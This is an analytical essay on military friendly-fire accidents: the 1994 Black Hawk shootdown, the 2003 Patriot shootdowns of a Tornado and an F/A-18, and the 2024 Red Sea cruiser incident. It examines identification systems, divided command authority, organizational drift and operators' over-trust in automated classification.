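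| 0723–0726 | The fighters close in. Further challenges bring no reply | Friendly replies in Modes 1 and 2, intermittent but increasingly frequent |
| 0726–0728 | The fighters keep closing | Friendly replies without interruption |
| 0728–0730 | The visual passes end. The lead pilot calls "engaged" at about 0729 and fires about a minute later | Fighters and helicopters too close together to tell apart |

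The lead pilot reported the contact to the AWACS twice. The first time the zone controller answered "clean there", meaning that he saw nothing at that position, and this was true. The second time the answer was "hits there", meaning a radar contact. If the controller also had a friendly IFF reply on his screen by then, as the board's evidence suggests, the correct answer was "paints there". That answer would have told the pilots that the contact was sending a friendly signal. (Leveson and colleagues attribute the second answer to the en-route controller, who at least knew that the Black Hawks had taken off.)

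For about five minutes, the AWACS received evidence that the contact was friendly, and the signal was steady for two of those minutes. The board found that four officers had access to this information, but no evidence that any of them had noticed or recognized it. A replayed tape can show what was on a console but not what a controller saw, and several of the people who could have said what they saw were facing charges.

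The evidence from the fighters is even weaker. The lead pilot forgot to start his cockpit video recorder, so the main record of what his equipment displayed is his testimony, which changed. On the day of the accident he said his first challenge had produced a negative result in Mode 1 and a positive one in Mode 4. Nine days later he told the board that the positive reply had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to an anomaly in his equipment.

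### Why the wrong code does not explain the silence

The board's president, Major General James Andrus, said the Mode 1 reply was missing because the helicopters were sending code 42 and the fighters were looking for code 52. This explanation placed part of the blame on the Army crews. The Independent, reporting the findings in 1994, listed the helicopters' IFF setting among the errors, and Eflein later repeated Andrus's explanation.

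An Air Force task force then examined the F-15's interrogator, which at some settings displays any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever the code. The lead pilot had testified to four challenges, but the board's report cited only three. He had made one of those three at an any-code setting. He used the same setting for the omitted challenge, when he was closer to the helicopters and the AWACS was receiving their replies increasingly often. A reply with code 42 should therefore have appeared on his display, and so should the helicopters' Mode 2 replies, which carried the correct codes. GAO agreed with this analysis and called the board president's conclusion erroneous.

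The president told GAO that differences between the pilot's two accounts made it hard to determine the number of challenges. This is a fair reason for caution, but it applies to both explanations. The wrong code might still explain the lack of a Mode 1 response, but only if the pilot misremembered his settings.

The wrong code has no bearing on Mode 4, which depends on an encrypted key, although Leveson and colleagues mistakenly connect the two. The president's opinion, which GAO reprinted, said that the cause of the failure in Mode 4 could not be established and listed five possibilities:

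- Both pilots selected the wrong interrogation mode.
- Both interrogators processed the helicopters' signals incorrectly.
- Both helicopters had incorrectly loaded codes.
- Two helicopters replying close together with the same code garbled each other's signals.
- Mountains interrupted the line of sight.

The physical evidence did not settle the question. Tests a few days later found nothing wrong with the lead aircraft's interrogator, but the wingman's could not display Mode 4 signals from the test set. Laboratories later took both interrogators apart and found no fault that would have affected their operation. The crash destroyed one helicopter's transponder. The other was on when it was hit, but laboratory tests could not show whether it had been fully working.

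The commander of the US Army in Europe objected to the third possibility, saying that nothing in the board's report supported it. The one-second reply is some evidence for his view, because if it was genuine, at least one helicopter had the right key. Garbling or terrain would better explain a reply that appeared and then vanished. There is no second Mode 4 reading to compare, so nobody can establish much more. The AWACS crew had to check Mode 4 on every aircraft entering Iraq, but many crew members believed that the requirement did not cover helicopters, and there is no evidence that anyone checked these two.

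### The visual check

Without a lasting reply, the pilots had to identify the aircraft by eye. The lead pilot flew past a helicopter that was flying low along a valley. He was traveling at about 450 knots and, by his account, passed 1,000 feet to one side of it and 500 feet above it. He told GAO that he looked for three or four seconds. He took it for a Hind, a Soviet-built attack helicopter that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks that day on stub wings that resembled the Hind's weapon mounts. Air Force training photographs showed Black Hawks from the ground and without these tanks. Iraqi Hinds were desert tan and the Black Hawks were dark green, but the pilots had not learned that difference.

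The lead pilot asked his wingman, the more senior officer and the squadron's commander, to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds. The wingman's pass had been farther away and had lasted two or three seconds, and he had seen two helicopters but could not tell their type. He answered "tally two". The lead pilot took this as agreement that they were Hinds, but the wingman later said he meant only that he saw two helicopters.

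The gap in the schedule made this mistake much more likely, because the pilots had not been told to expect any friendly helicopters. With more information, they would have had good reason to doubt that the helicopter they saw was Iraqi. According to Eflein, the last Iraqi aircraft to enter the zone had been a jet, fifteen months earlier, and the task force's intelligence staff had no sign of Hinds operating in northern Iraq. American helicopters flew there regularly.

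### Who could have called off the attack

The air component's representative aboard the AWACS, known as the airborne command element, was meant to be the "eyes and ears" of the component's director of operations. The board reported as fact that this officer "had no decision-making authority". Its source was a former commander of the air component, who had left the post several days before the accident. The board relied on him because it believed all authority for air operations came from the commander.

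GAO concluded that he was wrong and that the board already had evidence to show it. The director of operations had testified that he gave the officer authority to end a mission and bring every aircraft home. Under the airspace control order, the officer's direction was final. The commander who held the position on 14 April had also told the board that it was one of command and control.

An incident about a week earlier supports GAO's reading. F-15 pilots were preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft they believed was inside the no-fly zone. The officer on duty determined that it was outside and suspected it was bait for a trap. He told the pilots to "knock off" the attack. They did not respond to several calls, and turned back only when he ordered them to return to their patrol point or to base. That evening some F-15 pilots asked him whether he was a "combat player". The director of operations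 backed him and told the F-15 representative that the officer's word was final. The board did not know about this instruction. GAO could not establish whether the wingman had attended the meeting where the director gave it, although officials said the whole fighter community knew about the incident.

So the authority existed, but using it a week earlier had taken repeated calls. On 14 April the officer heard the pilots discuss the intercept, and he testified that he was trying to put together a plan in case it was another trap. He did not think they had committed to an attack, and their speed surprised him. The rules required the pilots to report to him, but they did not. GAO thought it was difficult to predict whether a report would have changed the outcome.

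The rules of engagement allowed a pilot to destroy any Iraqi military aircraft north of the 36th parallel once he had identified it, even if it was not acting in a hostile way. Eflein writes that the pilots did not need clearance from the AWACS, but Leveson and colleagues say that an officer aboard the plane had to approve the release of missiles. According to GAO, the pilots had to report an unidentified aircraft, and the officer could then stop them.

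The F-15 pilots had time to ask. The helicopters were flying at about 130 knots, away from the security zone, and posed no threat to an F-15. The mission director said that the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters reached the 36th parallel. The task force commander suspected that the pilots hurried because F-16s, whose pilots had made the operation's only previous fighter kill, would enter the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. Neither F-15 pilot's reported testimony confirms this.

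### Duty, information and authority at each handoff

In the table below, "authority" means the power to stop the attack or, at the earlier handoffs, to correct the mistake in time.

| Handoff | Duty | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter flight plan to fighter schedule | Operations officer, who did not know it | Helicopter detachment; joint operations centre | Task force commander |
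| New code and frequency at the border | Helicopter crews, whom nobody had told | Air component, which issued both | AWACS controllers |
| En-route controller to zone controller | Unclear; no procedure for helicopters | En-route controller, in part | Senior director |
| AWACS to fighters | Zone controller and his supervisors | On the consoles, apparently unnoticed | Air component's officer aboard |
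| Fighters to the air component's officer | Both pilots | Officer knew of the intercept but had no flight plan | The same officer |
| Wingman to lead pilot | Wingman, once asked to confirm | Wingman, who knew he had not identified the type | Lead pilot; wingman, by speaking up |

The wingman comes closest to having had the duty, the knowledge and the power to act. He had a direct question to answer, he knew that he could not confirm the identification, and saying so might have led to a second pass. At the other handoffs, duty, knowledge and power were split, often between the Army and the Air Force. The task force commander held the lowest post with authority over both services. He also had the duty to act, so his responsibility depends largely on whether he should have known that the arrangements were failing.

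### Practical drift

An official who took part in the later inquiries counted more than 130 separate mistakes that contributed to the accident. The sociological puzzle is how so many people made them at once in an operation that had run safely for three years.

Scott Snook, an Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organizational behaviour, tried to answer this in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He had once been hit by friendly fire. He analyses the accident separately for individuals, groups and organizations, then connects them through a mechanism he calls practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

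The drift begins with rules that planners write for an operation whose parts depend closely on each other. On most days the units work more independently, and people in each one find quicker ways to do their own work. Nothing goes wrong, so newcomers learn these shortcuts as normal practice, but each unit still assumes that the others follow the written rules. This becomes dangerous on the rare day when the units do depend closely on each other and their separate habits no longer fit together.

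Much of the record matches this description. The helicopter crews kept their Turkish code because they usually turned back at Zakhu. The AWACS controllers left helicopters on the en-route frequency for the same reason. The board's legal adviser said that reporting to the air component's officer "may not have been common practice" among fighter pilots. On 14 April the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone, and the F-15 pilots relied on the written rule that nobody should be there before them.

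Other failures are harder to explain as drift from procedure. The gap in the schedule opened in September 1991 because the plan wasn't updated when the organization changed, so no one drifted away from a working procedure. The Black Hawk was missing from the list of aircraft without anti-jamming radios because of a drafting omission. The pilots who ignored the "knock off" calls were resisting a rule that someone was trying to enforce.

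### Leveson's control structure

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In her STAMP model, described in *Engineering a Safer World*, safety depends on constraints that each level of an organization imposes on the level below. Accidents happen when those constraints are missing or nobody enforces them. The analyst first draws the hierarchy and states the constraint at each level, which in this case was that nobody fires on friendly aircraft. The analyst then looks for the control actions that failed to uphold each constraint and asks why they seemed reasonable to the people who took them. Usually a controller had a false picture of the situation, received poor feedback or shared a task without a clear division of responsibility.

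In this model, an accident can happen without anything breaking. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) criticizes two older theories of organizational accidents for, among other faults, confusing reliability with safety. The Black Hawk case shows the difference, because all the equipment worked as intended apart from a possible fault in the IFF. But the Air Force had moved to a newer type of radio before the Army. Leveson and colleagues call this asynchronous evolution, meaning that one part of a system changes without a matching change in the parts that depend on it. The plan that nobody updated in 1991 is another example.

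The most useful part of their analysis concerns the task force commander, who flew as a passenger in the Black Hawks and had the impression that the AWACS was following them properly. He was also an active F-16 pilot and saw the helicopter flights on the schedule at F-16 briefings, so he concluded that every squadron received the same information. His personal checks misled him because the squadron he flew with was the one that had obtained the schedules for itself. A formal audit of what each squadron received would probably have shown him the difference.

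The two explanations overlap a good deal. Leveson and colleagues also describe procedures drifting towards whatever is most efficient, but they treat this drift as normal and the lack of any check on it as the failure. If drift is the whole problem, retraining everyone in the written rules should help, at least for a while. But on Leveson's account, the same habits would return unless someone monitored them, and retraining could not fix rules that were incomplete from the start.

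Snook disagrees with Leveson and colleagues about one handoff between the two AWACS controllers. He attributes the controllers' silence partly to a broken computer terminal, which kept them from sitting side by side as usual. Leveson and colleagues reply that the en-route controller normally kept control of the helicopters even when the two sat together. Snook may still be right that a controller in the next seat would have overheard something, but Leveson and colleagues seem right about the formal transfer, and they concede that informal talk was more likely in the usual seats.

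The accident is weak evidence for either theory, because both were fitted to it afterwards and some of the 130 mistakes would support almost any theory of organizations. Leveson and colleagues chose the case to evaluate their own model, and they already knew which constraints had failed when they wrote them down.

Their claim that the higher levels of command were unaware of the problems also needs qualifying. They cite testimony that helicopter pilots complained in October 1993 that fighters locked radar onto them too often, and asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots. According to Eflein, Black Hawk crews had sometimes released decoys and dropped behind cover when their warning equipment showed a radar tracking them, once with the task force's operations officer aboard. Pilots from the F-15 squadron had also intercepted a Russian aircraft that was missing from their flow sheet. They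 identified it correctly, but complained loudly at meetings after learning that the task force staff had known about the flight. The commander recognized that he had too little oversight of the F-15s and asked more than once for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff. A general outside the task force refused, saying he had none to spare.

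## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns: aircraft classified as missiles

In 1994 two pilots saw friendly helicopters and mistook them for Iraqi ones, whereas in 2003 computers supplied the wrong identification and soldiers who could not see the aircraft had to decide whether to believe it. The soldiers' Patriot batteries were deployed to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no orders to defend against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile heading for their radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted up to 40 American and 22 allied Patriot units in the war. These units engaged all nine of the Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, and the only two aircraft that American Patriots hit were friendly.

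### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery consists of launchers, a radar and a control station in a cabin on the back of a truck. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a Texas television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battalion during the invasion, describes two soldiers sitting side by side in the cabin. One is the officer in charge of firing, and the other uses a joystick to select a track and start identifying it. Several batteries report to a battalion command post, where an officer called the tactical director can order them to engage.

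The Patriot's computer calculates each object's height, speed and path from the radar echoes and compares them with stored criteria for aircraft and types of missile. For a ballistic missile, it also estimates the launch point and the point of impact. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the crew sees the result as an icon on a screen. They have to press a tab to see the figures behind the icon, which show, for instance, whether the object is flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft.

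Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that in semi-automatic mode the battery does not fire until an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode it fires at anything that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight, or put the launchers on standby so that they cannot fire. The crew has very few other ways to influence the computer's decisions in automatic mode.

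Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. An engineer at Raytheon, the manufacturer, told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. The logic was reasonable for Safeguard, because there would have been little time to decide and a false alarm would have mattered less than a missed warhead. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are more ambiguous.

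When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step. The Army came out of the war very confident in the system, although a congressional investigation later concluded that Patriots had destroyed no more than four of 47 Iraqi Scuds. There were also stories of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley says the Army then cut crews' training and the experience it required of them.

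### The Tornado

On 23 March, a Patriot battery destroyed ZG710, the second of a pair of Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Its ground crew had tested the Mode 4 transponder before the engines started and found it working, but their procedures did not require them to test the other modes. A British missile unit that regularly challenged departing aircraft did not report this one or log a fault.

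The Royal Air Force board, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published, found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. Its transponder may therefore have been silent on the flight into Iraq and back. The navigator checked the switches at the right times and they were set correctly, but some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The air commanders had a procedure for aircraft whose transponders had failed, but it could help only crews who knew about the failure.

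A controller may have been able to tell ZG710's crew that their aircraft was not responding to challenges. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, observes that controllers commonly challenge aircraft as they enter controlled airspace. Neither the British board nor the Defense Science Board mentioned any such check on ZG710. If a controller did challenge the aircraft and noticed that it did not respond, the controller did not pass that information on.

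The pilot had just begun his descent and was at 17,938 feet when the Patriot missile hit. As the aircraft started down, its path had met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The board thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But waiting is dangerous if the target really is a missile, and the Army had taught its crews to fire early.

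The crew's only check was the IFF challenge. A missing IFF reply was already one of the characteristics the computer used to recognize a hostile missile, so it had helped produce the classification and did not independently confirm it.

The missing Mode 1 codes are a similar case. The board concluded that their absence made the accident more likely, and McCarthy calls Mode 1 a double check on Mode 4. Mode 1 can provide that check when a fault affects only Mode 4. But if the transponder had lost power, as the board thought most likely, it would not have replied in either mode, so loading the codes would not have prevented the shootdown.

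Early reports, including those that reached other Patriot crews, blamed the two dead airmen. News accounts said that the airmen had not switched on their IFF, and Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* carried a report that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for returning aircraft. The board found that the navigator had not switched the IFF off, accidentally or on purpose, and that the aircraft had kept to the published speed and height.

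### Who controlled the eight factors

The board listed eight contributory factors but did not say which organization controlled each. In a thesis supervised by Nancy Leveson, McCarthy used her STAMP model to assign failures to each level of command. Some of his assignments go beyond the evidence the board published. The table combines his analysis with the board's account of who commanded what, so the third column is partly inference.

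| Factor | What went wrong | Who controlled it | What they needed from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | Fitted anti-radiation missiles from anywhere in the world | Army developers and Raytheon; the Patriot battalion could have asked for narrower settings | Intelligence on Iraq's missiles |
| Rules of engagement | Did not stop a crew firing on a friendly aircraft with the wrong label | Land and air commands; the board named no author | Knowledge of how often labels were wrong |
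| Firing doctrine and training | Taught crews to fire early and trust the system; little practice with false alarms | US Army | Test results on false labels |
| Autonomous operation | Battery had no data link and saw only its own radar picture | Patriot battalion and land command | Communications equipment, still in transit |
| Patriot IFF procedures | No Mode 1 codes loaded | Battery and battalion | Current codes from the air command |
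| Tornado's IFF | Fault with no cockpit warning | Royal Air Force | A challenge from a controller in flight |
| Routes and airspace control | Return procedures ignored the batteries' positions and range | Air operations centre | Battery positions from the land command |
| Orders and instructions | Misleading guidance on flying without IFF | Royal Air Force or air operations centre | Details of how batteries treated silent aircraft |

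The first five factors were mainly the US Army's responsibility. However, American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Both accounts can be correct, since either a working transponder or narrower criteria would have prevented the loss.

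Most rows of the table also involve a handoff between organizations. The air operations centre wrote the return procedures, but to account for the missiles' range it needed to know where the land commander had put the batteries. The battery needed codes from the air side, and the board thought the battery's poor link to its own battalion might have made them harder to get. The air centre had tactical control of all air defence, but it could not direct the battery because it could hardly communicate with it.

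The two commands could communicate through liaison officers, who worked in both headquarters and at the local Air Force radar post, and through a combined headquarters in Qatar that was in charge of both. McCarthy concludes that the liaison was ineffective, but he infers this from the outcome. The board said only that there was "a breakdown in planning and communication". Burnham reports in *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated* that the air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, said on 5 April that his forces had taken every measure to avoid friendly fire. That claim is hard to reconcile with the board's finding about the return routes.

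Experts differ on whom the Patriot batteries answered to. Hawley says Patriot units work under the operational control of the Air Force, whereas the British board placed operational command with the land commander. The division still draws complaints. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), a pressure group, blames poor integration of Army and Air Force defences for the loss of aircraft that Iranian missiles destroyed on the ground.

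### An F-16 fires on a Patriot

On 24 March, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar. The crew in Kuwait had believed they were facing this kind of weapon. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported Central Command's statement that the missile damaged the radar and injured no one.

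According to Government Executive, the battery's crew had left it running automatically while they took cover, and the system had identified the F-16 as an enemy. The pilot believed that the radar belonged to an Iraqi missile battery. Some airmen already regarded Patriots as a threat. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes one F-16 pilot who complained that the batteries were "locking us up on a regular basis" and pointed out that there was now one fewer to target them.

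### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but they could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley infers that the commanders wanted a second look before any launch.

On the night of 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk after a mission near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), citing Central Command's findings, reports that one Patriot battery identified an F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. The reports reinforced one another, and the soldiers at all three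 sites grew "increasingly confident". The second battery fired two interceptors, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

It is not clear that anyone decided to fire. The Washington Post wrote that the command post ordered the launch, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command more narrowly. In that account, the command post ordered the battery "to launch status", two missiles were launched, and "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated in the process".

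This fits Hawley's account, in which the tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure. White saw the launch as two flashes and tried to evade the missiles. His father said the missiles reached his son in less than ten seconds, which was all the time anyone had to abort them.

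Hawley and Central Command also disagree about what was on the screens. Central Command says the soldiers mistook an aircraft for a missile, while Hawley says electromagnetic interference produced a track where there was no object. In Hawley's account, the interceptors flew towards the false track and switched on their own seekers, which detected the F/A-18 nearby.

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longstanding critic of Patriot, gave MIT Technology Review a similar explanation. He suggested that batteries placed close together had picked up each other's radar signals, and that the computers had then matched the resulting false targets with real aircraft. If so, tighter criteria for telling aircraft from missiles might not have saved White, and part of the responsibility lies with whoever positioned so many radars so close together.

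The available evidence may never settle this question. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, and that soldiers had often complained about breakdowns and a shortage of spares. The Defense Science Board said that, across the friendly-fire incidents, there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

### When two batteries agree

Unlike the crew in Kuwait, the soldiers at Karbala had several sites reporting the same thing, which gave them a reason to be confident. But such agreement is strong evidence only if the sites' errors are independent.

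Suppose, for illustration, that there are 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. A battery recognizes every real missile, but also labels one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. For each real missile there will be four false ones, so a single report is right one time in five. If a second battery makes errors at the same rate and quite independently, the two will agree on a false missile only 0.004 times for each real one:

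> 1/(1 + 0.004) ≈ 99.6 percent

A commander could reasonably act on that. Now suppose that half of the first battery's errors have a cause that also affects the second, such as interference or a shared fault in the software. Two false missiles then remain for each real one:

> 1/(1 + 2) ≈ 33 percent

Two matching reports would be wrong twice as often as they were right. The batteries were the same kind of system, and interference may have affected both. If so, the link between them could have made the soldiers more confident in a wrong classification, when it should have given them better information. The battery in Kuwait had the opposite problem of too little contact with anyone else.

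### Warnings before the war

Riggs had seen false tracks in the weeks before the invasion. Once, soldiers in Kuwait were watching what looked like an incoming missile when a Raytheon employee shouted at them not to shoot. They told Riggs they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. A battalion officer wrote daily reports about the false tracks and said these went to higher command. The battalion commander demanded an explanation from a Raytheon representative. The company's on-site trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so the crews could not practise with them.

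A battery in Jordan had the same problem before the invasion. According to an internal Army review that Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about it. White's father told Riggs that the only warning his son, a pilot, received was the news about the Tornado.

Riggs is a good witness to what he saw in Kuwait, but he had left the battery by 2 April, and his account of the shootdown comes from unnamed sources. At least one detail he got from Army sources looks wrong. They told him the Tornado had appeared on the radar as a cruise missile, but the British board, the Defense Science Board and Hawley all say it appeared as an anti-radiation missile.

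The weakness of electronic identification was also already known before the shootdowns. Government Executive describes a briefing in which the Army's Center for Lessons Learned said that too few aircraft had been positively identified during exercises in the region. Sometimes so many interrogators challenged a transponder at once that they overloaded it. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said that joint tests had revealed communications problems in air defence as early as the early 1990s.

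Ignorance is therefore a reasonable excuse for the crews, but a weaker one for the people who received the test results and daily reports, because they had reason to expect this kind of mistake.

### The Defense Science Board's review

The Defense Science Board's task force met between August 2003 and June 2004 and published an unclassified summary in January 2005. It judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" but found three shortfalls related to friendly fire, two of which were not limited to Patriot.

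The task force found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" and was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it, since exercises had repeatedly shown the same problem. It also pointed out that if each of 60 Patriot units had observed all 41,000 flights, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters, so even a very rare failure could be expected to kill someone.

The second shortfall was that Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis ships did not share one picture of the sky. The links and software needed to exchange and match their tracks did not exist, although people tended to assume that the systems did this routinely. A battery could be "very much alone", with only a weak connection to its own battalion.

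The third concerned Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired few missiles, and the sky was full of coalition aircraft. The task force put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1 and recommended giving operators more control.

Raytheon used the first two findings to its advantage. When MIT Technology Review asked about the shootdowns, a company spokesman accurately quoted the task force's remark that two of the main shortfalls "transcend" Patriot and said that only the Army could discuss what it had done about them, but he did not mention the third finding.

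Coyle was blunter in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. He argued that the coalition controlled the sky, so almost any aircraft in it was friendly, and that Patriot needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement" if it could not tell aircraft from missiles. His argument is persuasive for the anti-radiation missile rule, because few enemy weapons could have fitted that label. It is harder to apply to ballistic missiles, which Iraq was firing and which might have carried chemical warheads.

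### The Army Research Laboratory's study

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory to help work out how a crew could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the work. Vane wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where the two shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than have them reconstructed again after the boards of inquiry had already examined them.

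The team spent the summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing people at Fort Bliss, and watching Patriot crews train and operate. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) summarizes the results. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around the soldiers who use it.) The study was a case analysis with no comparison group, so the team could not measure how much each cause contributed.

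Two of the 11 Patriot engagements, or 18 percent, were friendly fire. That rate is alarming, but it rests on very few cases. If the 11 engagements were a random sample from a longer run, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. The rate also depends heavily on how much the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at defended areas instead of nine, the same two mistakes, which killed three airmen, would have produced a rate of about 2 percent. For a pilot, the more relevant figure is two losses in about 41,000 sorties.

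The study traced the accidents to what it called undisciplined automation. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators. Nobody had worked out exactly what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and the information never reached the training courses.

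Crews learned drills for set situations and got little practice judging ambiguous ones. The Army's own board called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training, and criticized an organizational culture of "trusting the system without question". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

Hawley found that the people testing Patriot and the people training its operators each relied on the other group to catch the system's classification errors. The testers assumed that operators would compensate for wrong classifications but never tested whether they could, while the trainers taught operators that the classifications were reliable. When tests did reveal problems with human performance, development teams usually dismissed them as training issues to be fixed later, and most were never fixed. Hawley also criticizes his own colleagues, the MANPRINT specialists,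 for not raising the alarm.

These conclusions call for some caution. Vane told the team at the outset that he suspected an "absolute trust in automation", and they found roughly that. Hawley was hardly neutral, since he had been warning the Army about it since 1992. But the warning also counts in his favour, because he made it 11 years before the shootdowns. A later test of new Patriot software, with a different unit, also produced simulated friendly fire under similar conditions, which is better evidence of a general problem than another reading of the 2003 documents would be.

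### Supervising or confirming

Both reviews concluded that soldiers should make the final decision to fire, but that does not help much if they simply approve whatever is on the screen. To do more than that, a crew needs evidence that the computer has not already used, some idea of when the computer tends to be wrong, and enough time to weigh the two.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had little means of supervising the system. They could see only their own battery's picture, their only check repeated one the computer had already taken into account, and they had not learned how to recognize a false alarm. The British board said they had about one minute, while Hawley wrote in 2007 that the decision took less than ten seconds. He may have been describing a shorter part of the sequence. The board had access to witness statements, so its figure deserves more weight. A minute would have been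 long enough to look at the aircraft's speed, and perhaps to see its path change, but too short to consult battalion headquarters through another battery's radio.

Riggs's sources say that on the night White died, the computer also labelled the other F/A-18 as a missile, and a battery about 100 miles further south received orders to launch. Its officers waited, examined the flight data and held their fire. They had more time because they were further from the supposed threat. The next day, according to the same sources, one battery had fifteen apparent missiles on its radar display and had lost contact with the command post. Its officers were allowed to fire but did not because they no longer trusted the system.

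That was the same battery whose launchers had fired the night before, and White's father told the Washington Post that he did not hold its soldiers responsible. Overnight, they had come to distrust the same equipment. Such distrust is also risky, because one of the fifteen tracks might have been a real missile. Hawley accepts that operators who interfere too much could be overwhelmed in a mass attack, and he still wants an automatic mode for that case. He objects to using it with crews who cannot tell when to override it, because a poorly trained crew leaves the Army with what he calls "a de facto fully automated system".

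If Hawley's account of 2 April is right, nobody confirmed the launch that killed White. The tactical director had the authority to order a launch but thought he had not yet done so. The soldiers at the battery could know that their system was in automatic mode, but not that the director meant them only to prepare. Commanders had introduced the standby arrangement to make firing more deliberate, but it gave the word "ready" the effect of an order to fire. They had a duty to make sure that both the command post and the batteries understood this.

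## The 2024 Red Sea shootdown: failed data links inside one service

In the Red Sea shootdown of December 2024, the ship that fired, the jets it fired on and the staff who could have intervened all belonged to the same US Navy carrier strike group, under one admiral. The case is therefore a good test of whether the boundary between services explains the shootdowns of 1994 and 2003, when the Army and the Air Force shared the work of identifying aircraft but had different equipment and separate chains of command.

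The cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18s approaching the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman to land for anti-ship cruise missiles. It fired a missile at each jet, hitting the first and narrowly missing the second. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived. The Navy published its investigation, with heavy redactions, in December 2025. The report is 152 pages long, according to Air Force Times. It includes testimony from both aircrews, whereas nobody aboard the aircraft lost in 1994 and 2003 survived to testify.

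The first shot came at about 2325 UTC on 21 December, which was 2:25 a.m. on 22 December in the Red Sea. That is probably why the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* gives the date as 21 December, while U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives it as 22 December.

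### One admiral, three commands

The strike group divided its air defence between two commanders, an arrangement somewhat like those between services. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer that quotes the investigation at length, describes their roles. Gettysburg's captain commanded the group's air and missile defence as well as his own ship. Another commander, aboard the carrier, controlled the fighters that patrolled against incoming attacks. The admiral and his staff, also aboard the carrier, supervised both.

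They worked by "command by negation", which means that a subordinate commander acts on his own judgement unless a superior countermands him. This saves time when missiles are approaching, but it works only if the ship, the air wing and the staff know each other's plans and habits. They had little chance to learn them:

- Gettysburg and Truman spent nearly 60 percent of their time under way apart.
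- Gettysburg was with the group on only 23 percent of its flying days in the first three months of the deployment.
- In the 45 days before the shootdown, the ship operated with the group on seven.

The last figure probably matters most, because it covers the period just before the accident. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day joint training voyage to two days. One strike-group official told investigators there had been no time to find out what did not work and try something else. Truman entered the Red Sea on 14 December, and Gettysburg followed on 18 December, three days before the shootdown.

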